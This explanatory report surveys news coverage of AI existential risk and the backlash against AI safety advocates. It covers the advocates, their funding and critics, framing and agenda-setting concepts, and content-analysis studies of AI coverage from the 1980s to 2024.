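# Press Coverage of AI Risk and Hostility Toward AI Safety Advocates

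## Who the advocates are and what is meant by backlash and framing

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, scientists, campaigners and some employees of AI companies have publicly warned that advanced AI could do severe harm. The gravest warnings concern existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control of the future from humans. An AI safety advocate is a person or group that warns of severe harm and asks for limits on the technology. News coverage of the warnings has moved between alarm, enthusiasm and dismissal, while the advocates have met hostility from investors, government officials, other critics of AI and part of the public. The causes of the changes in coverage may differ from the causes of the hostility. Editors can drop the subject without disliking the advocates, and a politician can attack the advocates while coverage favours them.

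### The people who warn

Most advocates come from universities, the AI industry or both, according to *Doomers and boosters*, a September 2026 who's who by the news agency AFP, published in The Standard. The best-known academics are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work that underlies modern AI. Both began to speak out in the months after ChatGPT's release. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, had by then been arguing for most of two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity.

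Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI long worked on the mathematics of making advanced AI safe and paid little attention to the public, but that has changed. Yudkowsky wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Transformer's account of the movement in spring 2026, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, describes Soares on a book tour and at a street protest. The Center for AI Safety, another research institute, published a statement in 2023 that acknowledged a risk of extinction from AI. Kaste reported for NPR in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* that even the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

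Other groups mainly campaign. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, organised a widely publicised letter that called for a six-month halt in training the most advanced systems. Silicon Valley ignored it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). The institute's 2025 petition went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human minds, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Signatories included Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and the institute now lists 134,015 signatures.

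ControlAI, a British nonprofit, tries to reach people through video. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. PauseAI is a network of volunteers who want an international pause. Stop AI, a smaller group in California, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices to press for it. Street protests have been small. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined a march on Anthropic's office in March 2026.

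Other advocates come from inside the AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction by the mid-2030s. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by calling for a slowdown. Amodei fits the definition of an advocate awkwardly because Anthropic builds the kind of system he warns about, which critics call hypocrisy.

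The advocates want different things. At the mild end, the Future of Life Institute asks for safety standards like those for airlines and medicines. This is compatible with its call for a ban, because the standards would apply to existing AI and the ban to a kind that does not exist yet. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee and a major donor, favours certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. The marchers outside Anthropic asked AI executives to commit to a pause if all the others did too. The advocates also disagree about how close their ties to the industry should be. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's story, Kokotajlo warned of a real risk that many people in the movement are "too cozy with AI companies".

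### Who pays

A few wealthy donors provide most of the money. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, estimates that it spent $400 million on AI safety in 2025 and will spend about $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed about $60 million in 2025, and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund directed $35 million. Many of these figures are the compiler's best guesses. They also include money for academic research and training, so they are a poor measure of how much the campaigners have to spend.

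One campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, has audited accounts. Its *Finances* page shows that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other organisations and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, whose 2021 gift serves partly as an endowment. The institute takes no money from governments or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever humans can. But Elon Musk funded its first research grants.

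Much of AI safety's early money and talent came through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where donations and careers will do the most good. The movement began with a focus on global poverty, and many of its members later turned to the risk of catastrophes such as pandemics and runaway AI. Transformer calls AI safety and effective altruism distinct but "deeply entangled". The Future of Life Institute, however, says on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page that it has no affiliation with the movement.

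The donors also have ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in the company early. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found what is now Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. Critics emphasize these connections, which have also begun to matter in elections. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 US election cycle by mid-October.

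### Those who oppose or criticise them

The advocates' most direct opponents want AI to develop faster. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) distinguishes effective accelerationists from the "tech right". Effective accelerationists argue that AI will speed up medicine, raise productivity and take over dangerous work, so restrictions hold back these benefits. The tech right shares that optimism and adds that rules would slow American companies and let China overtake them. Its leading figures include the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued against a slowdown, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, objects that small companies cannot afford to comply with safety rules.

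This camp has money and access to government. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on US elections) that supports candidates friendly to AI. According to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026), it started with more than $100 million. An interest in selling AI does not explain every dissenter's views, though. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has disputed their warnings for years as a scientist.

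The political right is also divided. Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson worry about jobs, children and the power of technology companies. In September 2026 Bannon joined the socialist senator Bernie Sanders at a conference in Washington to call for restrictions on AI. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, while Bannon wanted a slower pace and a technological quarantine of China.

Researchers who study the damage AI does now, such as bias, fraud or harm to children, have a different criticism. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's team on the ethics of AI, is the best known. Members of this group, often called "AI ethics", want regulation as much as the advocates do, but they tend to think the industry overstates the speed of progress. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, from late 2025, adds that they have often dismissed artificial general intelligence as science fiction or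 a scam. In their view, talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Merve Hickok, whose nonprofit works on fairness and accountability in AI, complains that the money behind the rival camps has polarised policymakers at a time when civil rights need their attention. Other sceptics regard AI as a "normal technology", powerful but subject to the same slow process of adoption and control as earlier inventions.

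### Frame, tone, salience and agenda-setting

Reporters who agree on every fact about these quarrels can still write very different stories, because they frame them differently. Many researchers use the definition Entman (1993) gave in *Framing*, that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally, or what to do about it. A text need not do all four. Entman's example is American foreign reporting in the Cold War, which treated civil wars abroad as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as aggressors and recommended support for the other side.

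The information a frame omits can matter as much as the information it includes. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 percent preferred the programme that would save 200 people for certain to a gamble with the same average result. When the outcomes were described as deaths, only 22 percent chose the identical programme, under which 400 would die. In *Framing Theory*, De Vreese and Lecheler note that scholars share no single definition of a frame. They prefer an older definition, in which a frame is a central story line that gives events their meaning.

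Coverage of Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown that followed shows how framing works with AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* treated the resignation as one of a run of warnings from insiders. It identified the problem as the speed of AI development and looked for a remedy from lawmakers, who were at last paying attention. It also made a moral judgement in the insiders' favour, arguing that if the warnings were marketing, worried employees would not have to quit to voice them. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, in the partisan newsletter Dossier, described a power grab. It said Coxon "helped trigger the latest panic", blamed a network of founders and activists who want to be gatekeepers, named American sovereignty and small competitors as the victims, and argued that the right response is to refuse. NPR presented the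 same resignation as a new round in a contest between factions, and spent most of its guide explaining who belongs to which. That frame has hardly any villain and no remedy, and it gives readers little help in deciding whether Coxon was right.

Tone is how favourable or unfavourable a text is toward its subject, and two texts can share a tone but differ in their frames. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, was as unfriendly to the September warnings as *Dossier* was, and both suspected a scheme against smaller rivals. But Ahmed blamed corporations seeking influence over regulation in an industry with soaring costs, whereas *Dossier* blamed an ideological movement and feared for American independence. Software that counts negative words would classify the two articles alike. Entman warned against this kind of count because it gives every positive or negative statement equal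 weight and so can miss what most readers take away.

Salience has two meanings in this literature. Entman uses it to mean the prominence of a piece of information within a text. Pollsters and political scientists more often use it to mean how important people consider an issue relative to others, which is the sense that matters for politics. A person may tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity and still vote based on food prices. In autumn 2026, after a steep rise, AI was 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, in one American ranking that Zvi quoted.

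Agenda-setting is the influence of the news on salience in that second sense. The political scientist Bernard Cohen had written that the press often fails to change its readers' opinions but is "stunningly successful" at choosing the subjects on which they form them. McCombs and Shaw first tested this idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign and reported the results in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying, and coded the political news in nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town. The emphasis on each issue in the main news items had a correlation of 0.967 with the voters' judgements of its importance, where 1 would be a perfect match.

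McCombs and Shaw said that a correlation does not prove influence. Editors might have followed the public, or both might have followed events. The correlation also compares voters as a group with the media as a group, so it cannot show that any one person changed their mind after reading the news. Later researchers extended the theory from which issues people think about to which features of an issue come to mind. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) observed in *Agenda-Setting Research* that this brought the theory closer to framing. The distinction matters for AI because a surge of stories could move the subject up the public's list of concerns without making anyone friendlier to the people who raised the alarm.

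### Three things called the AI backlash

Journalists use "the AI backlash" for at least three attitudes. One is hostility to the technology, including its use in schools, art or friendship and the data centres that run it. Another is hostility to the companies and their owners. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has reported from inside both the industry and the opposition to it, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that public anger has more to do with distrust of concentrated corporate power than with technical concerns. According to Sun, people accept that a driverless taxi may be safer or that a chatbot helps with their emails, but they object that AI's makers admit the dangers, carry on anyway and give everyone else no say.

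The third attitude is hostility to people who warn about AI risk. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) uses "backlash" in this sense to describe the weeks after Coxon's resignation, when social media accounts attacked former employees, organisations and public figures who had spoken about AI risk and accused them of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston thinks industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the attacks. The milder form of this hostility is ridicule. Sun told Qureshi that "doomer", a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI may destroy humanity, has become a mark of low status in Silicon Valley. Sun thinks the label steers young engineers away from safety work and has also been an effective insult in Washington.

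A person can hold any of these attitudes without the others. Sanders attacks the companies and sides with the advocates. In a post that NPR quoted, the US Defense Department set "Americanism" against effective altruism and promised that the country would stay dominant in AI, showing hostility to the advocates but enthusiasm for the technology. Many researchers who study immediate harms distrust both the companies and the advocates. Anthropic is the hardest case to classify because it is an AI company that also warns about AI. A critic who attacks it may resent its power, its product or its message.

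## How news coverage is measured, and what it showed before ChatGPT

To find out whether press coverage of AI as a whole has changed, researchers use content analysis, in which people or software systematically code the content of many texts and count the results. A handful of articles is not enough, because the press has published many thousands, and both critics and defenders of AI can find some that suit their argument. Most studies of the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 found that the press was favourable to AI but grew more critical towards the end of the 2010s. The reliability of that finding depends on how the researchers chose their articles and what they counted as criticism.

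### Collecting the articles

Researchers measuring news coverage first have to choose which outlets to study. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) observe that The New York Times is the dominant source in most of the largest studies. The newspaper's archive is long and open to automated searches, but much of the public gets its news from free websites. The researchers therefore used 18 of the world's most visited free news sites, which excluded The New York Times and The Washington Post because both charge for access.

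Either choice can shift the result. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* analyzed 7,840 articles and found that liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones, apparently because they worried more that AI would magnify social biases. The articles date from May 2019 to May 2021, according to PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (2023). If the pattern holds in other years, a sample based on The New York Times will look more critical than the American press as a whole.

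The choice of search terms also affects which articles a study counts. Piper and Pearman (2026), who compared coverage in North America, China, India and the Middle East in *The Many Morals of AI*, found that a search for "AI" also returns articles about Air India. Of the 48,201 articles that matched their search, only 8,924 were mainly about AI. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study of headlines in four languages, had to exclude the French verb form "ai" and references to Shakespeare as "the bard", since Bard was also a Google chatbot. It also had to include "A.I.", the spelling used by The New York Times. Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, searched for "automation" as well as "artificial intelligence", which adds stories about factories and lost jobs.

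Researchers also have to remove duplicates so that they don't count the same story more than once. News sites republish stories under new headlines, and databases may hold several copies of the same text. Cools and colleagues began with 43,732 articles from The New York Times and The Washington Post. Dropping very short pieces left 33,732, and dropping duplicates left 10,089.

### Coding by hand

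Human coders work from a codebook, a written list of questions to answer about every article. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), three graduate students recorded each article's topics and tone, the risks and benefits it mentioned, how specifically it discussed them, and whether it dealt with a single event or a broader issue.

Before the main work begins, several coders usually code the same articles separately so that the researchers can check their agreement. Coders who merely guessed would still agree some of the time. A common measure called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

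alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If two coders disagree about 10 percent of articles, and would disagree about 50 percent by guessing, Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 0.1/0.5, or 0.8. That is the usual standard for reliable coding, and researchers should not draw even tentative conclusions from values below 0.667. Tone is hard to code this reliably. *What's the Tone?* (Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues, 2020) used 22 student coders on Dutch economic news, where good and bad news should be fairly easy to tell apart. The students reached 0.80 for headlines but only 0.69 for whole articles.

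Human readers can notice sarcasm and implied blame, but their work is slow and expensive, so samples are small. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) add in *Computational frame analysis revisited* that coders may find the frames they expected to find. Checking whether coders agree does little to guard against this if they all share the expectation.

Researchers can cover more text by paying many people to code a little each. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) split New York Times articles into paragraphs and paid three online workers to rate each one. To decide how many of the three had to see a concern before it counted, they tested paragraphs about military uses of AI. When one vote was enough, about a fifth of the flagged paragraphs were false alarms. Requiring two votes removed the false alarms but also 41 percent of the genuine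 cases. They chose one vote because many concerns were rare, so their figures for how common a fear was are probably somewhat high. The direction of a trend should be less affected, since the same rule applied to every year.

### Coding by software

The simplest software measures tone with a word list, subtracting the number of negative words in a text from the number of positive ones. Boukes and colleagues point out that a headline announcing the end of a recession still contains the word "recession". Similarly, a story about software that detects deadly tumours is full of negative words but may be entirely favourable to AI.

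When Boukes and colleagues compared such tools with their human coders, the best one reached an alpha of 0.35 on whole articles, far below the minimum. The tools' scores also differed widely from one another. These were Dutch versions, which developers had tested less thoroughly than the English originals, but the best performer was a translation of LIWC, the word list behind the finding about liberal and conservative outlets. *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021), a second test on Dutch economic headlines, found no word list that came close to acceptable validity. The choice of list can determine a study's conclusion. In *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using 'off-the-shelf' dictionaries*, Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021) ran 37 scores on one collection of news and got a wide range of results on how its tone related to the US president's approval rating. Averages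 over many articles are more trustworthy than a single article's score because some errors cancel out.

Topic clustering needs no list of good and bad words. The software profiles each article by its most distinctive words, those frequent in that article and rare in the rest, and then groups articles with similar profiles. A related method, topic modelling, treats each article as a mixture of several topics. With both methods, the researcher chooses the number of groups and names each one after looking at its typical words. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, found one group with words such as "facial", "government", "privacy" and "law" and named it "A.I. & Governance". Clustering works well for finding out what articles are about, but it reveals little about their angle, since an article praising a diagnostic tool and one condemning it would probably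 both land in the health group. Nguyen and Hekman call their groups frames, but most of them are closer to topics, as Ryazanov and colleagues complain.

Frame semantics is a branch of linguistics in which a "frame" is a typical situation with a set of roles, not the angle of a news story. Ryazanov and colleagues give the example "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" The word "warning" signals the Warning frame, and the software marks "artists" as the Speaker and "against using AI-generated images" as the Topic. Once the software has marked tens of thousands of sentences, researchers can count how often someone warns about AI, or how often AI itself fills the role of a speaker, a helper or a thinker.

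A word list cannot make these distinctions. But Ryazanov and colleagues analysed only sentences that name AI, so they missed any that refer to it as "it" or "the technology". The software also made mistakes, such as misclassifying AI computer programs as research programmes. And a sentence that ridicules a warning can call up the same Warning frame as one that endorses it, which makes dismissal harder to detect.

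Many researchers now give the codebook to a large language model. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and checked whether the resulting statistics led to the right conclusion. Even with the best model, about 31 percent of the conclusions were wrong, usually because a real difference went undetected. Identifying frames was among the riskiest tasks. Kunjar and colleagues found that human coders consistently outperformed language models on American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Today's models are much more capable than those in either test, which should help, but in Baumann and colleagues' results better models reduced the risk of a false conclusion without removing it.

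### Counts, shares and baselines

Even if researchers code every article correctly, they still have to choose whether to report a count or a share. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles about AI in one year, and 10 of them mention human extinction. The next year they publish 1,000, and 50 mention it. The count has risen fivefold, but the share has fallen from 10 percent to 5 percent.

Whether coverage became more alarmist depends on the measure, so an advocate and a sceptic could each cite an accurate figure from the same articles. The public has five times as many chances to come across the idea of extinction, which matters if repetition makes an idea familiar. But a randomly chosen AI article is half as likely to mention extinction, so the typical article has become less alarming.

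Ryazanov and colleagues found that the number of sentences describing AI as thinking, speaking or the like rose from 190 in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 1,011 in the six months after. But such sentences fell from 3.22 percent to 2.33 percent of all sentences about AI.

The tone of AI coverage also needs to be compared with that of other news. Piper and Pearman had language models rate articles from 2022 to 2024, and estimated a 33 percent chance that a North American article about AI was negative, against 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. They also rated articles from the same outlets that their search had caught but that were not really about AI. For North America that figure was 41 percent, so outlets there were less negative about AI than about other subjects. AllSides' *Research Shows News Headlines Have Gotten More Negative* describes an analysis of 23 million headlines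 from 47 outlets popular in the United States, which found growing negativity since 2000. Some of any increase in negative AI coverage may be part of that trend.

### Three decades of AI in the newspapers

In the earliest of the four main studies, Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 for paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and found just over 8,000. Coverage fell after 1987, when enthusiasm and funding for AI collapsed, reached its lowest point in 1995, and rose steeply from late 2009. By 2016, the share of articles that discussed AI was more than four times the 2009 share, according to *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, HackerNoon's summary of the study for general readers. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

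Some specific fears still grew. The share of AI articles that mentioned a loss of human control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. The total number of AI articles was also rising steeply by the end of that period, so the number mentioning loss of control rose too, and it is fair to say that the newspaper paid more attention to this danger. The share started very low, however, and the workers marked only 231 mentions in thirty years. Worry about jobs also increased sharply, as did hopes for AI in medicine.

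Chuan and colleagues studied AI coverage in five American newspapers from January 2009 to September 2018. Of the articles they examined, 53 percent mentioned benefits and 48 percent mentioned risks, a much closer balance than Fast and Horvitz found. Business was the most common main topic, and business stories were far more likely to mention only benefits than only risks. The number of negative articles rose most in 2018, and the proportion that touched on ethics rose from 8 percent in 2017 to 27 percent in 2018. Articles described job losses and misuse of AI fairly concretely, but described threats to human existence vaguely.

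These results say more about the last three years of the period than about the first seven. Chuan and colleagues coded 399 articles and drew more of them from years with more coverage, which left four for 2009 and ten for 2014. Their "five newspapers" are also mostly one. The New York Times supplied 1,475 of the articles from which they sampled and the New York Post 14. (They give the total as 2,485, but the figures for the five papers add up to 2,211.)

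Nguyen and Hekman analyzed 3,098 articles published between 2010 and May 2021 in The New York Times, The Guardian and two technology publications, Wired and Gizmodo. They used software to sort the articles into 14 clusters and checked 210 of them by hand, with good agreement. Coverage nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, peaked in 2018 and then declined. The governance cluster grew from 2 articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and the tone became more critical. The two newspapers were slightly more negative than the technology publications.

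More than half of the articles contained a word from Nguyen and Hekman's list of risks. The list had categories for biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation, but none for extinction or loss of control. An article warning that AI would wipe out humanity would therefore not count as mentioning risk unless it also contained a word from one of those categories.

Cools and colleagues closely read about a thousand articles from two newspapers, dating back to 1985. They sorted them into ten frames, from "Gate to heaven", in which AI frees people from work, to "Frankenstein monster", in which people lose control. Like Fast and Horvitz, they found more optimism than pessimism overall. But they found coverage more pessimistic before 2000 than after, which does not fit the usual story of growing criticism.

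### Why the studies do not line up

The optimism arose because many stories about AI before ChatGPT were business stories about a product or a deal, and companies were often the source. The criticism came as AI moved from research into use. Nguyen and Hekman noticed that articles about research mentioned risks less often than articles about systems already in use, such as facial recognition. This suggests that much of the new criticism concerned immediate harms and had little to do with the advocates' warnings of catastrophe.

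Cools and colleagues probably disagree with the others because they count different things as negative. One of their dystopian frames, "Shortcoming", covers articles about AI that does not work well, such as a 1989 Washington Post piece on the failures of machine translation. Coverage from a period of disappointment would therefore count as dystopian even if nobody was afraid of AI. Another frame, "Frankenstein monster", includes machines that take people's jobs, so it cannot be used to measure existential risk. Fast and Horvitz looked at whether each paragraph was hopeful about AI's future, and found more optimism than pessimism in the same decades and partly in the same newspaper. Nguyen and Hekman scored tone from the words near a set of positive and negative terms, but their data start too late to show what happened before 2000.

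The studies also differ in how much of an article they judge. Fast and Horvitz count an article as expressing a concern if a single paragraph does, whereas the students who worked for Chuan and colleagues judged the tone of the whole article. None of the four studies compared AI stories with other news, so none can separate growing suspicion of AI from the general trend toward more negative headlines. Coverage certainly rose during the 2010s, as all four studies found. Criticism probably grew late in that decade, but it is uncertain by how much. There is little evidence on how the press covered extinction risk before ChatGPT.

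### Swings in 1958, 1973 and 2014

The tone of AI coverage swung back and forth long before anyone measured it. In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The New York Times reported that the Navy, which sponsored the machine, expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence. The reporters had only seen a computer learn to tell left from right after fifty attempts.

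Fifteen years later, the news from Britain was that AI had fallen far short of its promises. The mathematician James Lighthill had reached that conclusion in an assessment for the country's Science Research Council, and in 1973 the BBC televised a debate in which he dismissed the general-purpose robot as a mirage. His opponents included John McCarthy, the computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". British funding for AI research shrank afterwards. A scale from positive to negative would put Lighthill's verdict at the same end as a warning of extinction, even though he thought AI would achieve too little and people who fear extinction think it may achieve too much. Fast and Horvitz separated the two views by giving "lack of progress" its own category. In their data, that complaint peaked in 1988 and later declined, while fear of losing control grew.

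The counts do not go back as far as the perceptron or the Lighthill report because The New York Times offered only short summaries of its articles for 1956 to 1986. Just 40 of them mentioned AI, the first in 1977.

The third swing was towards fear. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a machine far cleverer than people might escape their control. That autumn Elon Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Their fame made the idea easy to report. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 New York Times article that introduces the dangers of AI as what worries people like Musk and Hawking. Between 2010 and 2015, "doomsday" was among the subject labels most closely tied to the newspaper's AI coverage.

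The trend began before the celebrities joined it. In 2009 the newspaper reported on computer scientists who were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Despite this fear, coverage stayed more optimistic than pessimistic through 2014 and 2015 in Fast and Horvitz's count.

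## Whose voices and which risks newsrooms choose

Newspapers were favourable to AI in the 2010s partly because companies supplied so many of the stories. Long before anyone issues a warning, newsrooms have also chosen whom reporters call for quotes, who on the staff covers AI, and what kinds of danger count as news. These habits strongly influence how an outlet frames the warning.

### The people reporters quote

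Nearly 60 percent of articles about AI in six British news outlets concerned a company's new product, announcement or initiative, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a company said it would solve.

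Academics could provide an independent check, but reporters rely on very few of them. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, listed the 150 most cited AI scholars at universities in Britain and another 150 in the United States, then counted how often major news outlets in each country had mentioned them since 1980. The ten most mentioned scholars received 77 percent of the mentions in Britain and 70 percent in the United States. More than half of the scholars were never mentioned. Scientific standing made no measurable difference, since the ten most cited scholars received 7.5 percent of the British mentions and 3.6 percent of the American ones.

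Ties to a company mattered far more. Scholars with such ties made up 16 percent of the sample and received 65 percent of the mentions. Companies also recruit researchers who are already well known, so this does not prove that company ties lead to coverage. But interviews with British technology journalists suggested ways they could. Companies have large press offices, and one journalist received at least one email mentioning AI every day. Reporters short of time go back to people who reliably give a usable quote. Some also rewrite quotes from other outlets' articles, so one appearance leads to several more.

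Industry sources can also raise alarm about AI. Elon Musk, who had been warning about AI since 2014, came up in 12 percent of the British articles, though that figure counts any reference to him and some articles may have mentioned him for other reasons. Reliance on industry sources may therefore help AI safety advocates who have the credentials reporters already look for, such as researchers who resign from OpenAI or Anthropic, and hurt those who lack them, such as PauseAI volunteers.

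More recent work also finds a strong lean toward industry. Tech Policy Press's audit of The New York Times, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked for commercial technology companies. That is twice the share of industry sources in the British articles, but it comes from one American newspaper, so it does not show that the lean has grown. Only 3.5 percent of the people mentioned in the Times came from civil society organisations. The newspaper tended to use company insiders as its experts on what a technology could do, and to present outside experts as sceptics or contrarians whatever they were arguing. According to *AI hype in journalism*, the "AI" label also affects whom reporters quote. Reporters who wrote about automation used to quote mainly government officials and administrators, but turned to technology executives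 once the subject became "AI".

AI coverage in nine French national newspapers peaked in 2018, the year President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy. From 2016 to 2019, the articles mostly named big technology companies, French and European politicians, carmakers and defence contractors. The main exception was a small group around the communist newspaper L'Humanité, a trade union and the national ethics committee. Outside experts could still influence coverage. In 2015, an open letter about autonomous weapons, signed by Musk and Stephen Hawking among others, made the risks of AI a distinct theme in the French press.

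People whom French newspapers seldom quoted had more room on social media, though few of them resembled AI safety advocates. On Facebook, about 5 percent of the material on AI from 2016 to 2019 was talk of the apocalypse, much of it on pages devoted to mysticism and literature. From 2020 to 2022, 9 percent was conspiracy theories, many of which linked AI to Covid vaccines. On Twitter, now X, the group made up of left-wing users and critics of technology was less than half the size of the group that spread far-right and conspiracy content. Business and technology commentators outnumbered both groups.

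### Who writes the stories

Nguyen and Hekman counted 1,098 authors behind the articles they collected from The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo, but a handful of "A.I. alpha journalists" dominated the coverage. Cade Metz wrote close to 200 articles for Wired and The New York Times. Tom Simonite at Wired and George Dvorsky at Gizmodo were also unusually prolific, while The Guardian spread the work more evenly. Several authors wrote for more than one of the American outlets, but only a few wrote for both The Guardian and an American one.

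If one of these reporters finds extinction risk credible or silly, a large part of a newspaper's coverage may reflect that judgement. Agreement between Wired and The New York Times is weaker evidence of a consensus if the same people write for both. But the data stop in May 2021, and political, legal and education reporters have since started covering AI, which may have reduced the specialists' influence.

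The desk that handles a story probably affects which dangers it mentions. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen describes Canadian research that found that newspapers there treat AI more as business news than as science news and quote very few critics. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies from various countries, most of which found that coverage was positive about AI and emphasized economics.

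Nguyen and Hekman did not record which desk produced each article, but their results by topic fit the same pattern. Biased data came up in 69 percent of articles on governance, 30 percent of those on business and 11 percent of those on technology development. Stories about China and international competition mentioned cyberwar and cybercrime most often, along with surveillance. People who follow AI through the business pages will therefore read about different dangers from those who follow it through politics.

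Some press critics think commercial pressure pushes coverage toward the spectacular. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose work Nielsen summarises, describes an "AI panic" in which journalists emphasise possible extinction at the expense of present problems such as discrimination. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars who similarly thought that stories swung between AI as a threat and AI as a cure for everything, and that everyday uses went untold because they attract less attention and advertising. British journalists at tabloids and online outlets told Brennen and colleagues that they had to meet traffic targets. But the critics and scholars are giving opinions about coverage, and they may remember stories about killer robots better than stories about product launches.

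### How often the press mentions existential risk

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the broadest count of which AI risks make the news. The researchers gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 168 outlets in 27 countries. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to list every negative effect of AI that each article reported and to sort the effects into categories. This identified at least one negative effect in 16,312 articles.

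About half of these articles (50.6 percent) mentioned societal risks, such as lost jobs or faked election news. Legal and rights-related risks, including privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9 percent, cognitive risks such as overreliance on AI in 14.2 percent, and unsafe content such as sexual deepfakes in 8.3 percent. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 percent, ahead of only environmental damage at 1.9 percent. The existential category was fairly broad, including human extinction, AI working against human interests, and loss of control that leads to war.

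The 7.2 percent is a share of the articles that reported some harm. It equals about 1,180 articles, or just under 3 percent of all the AI articles collected. Extinction was therefore a minor subject, even in a period that included the open letters of 2023. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the press is obsessed with doomsday, but the count ignores prominence, because a front-page story about extinction and a passing mention in the last paragraph each count as one article.

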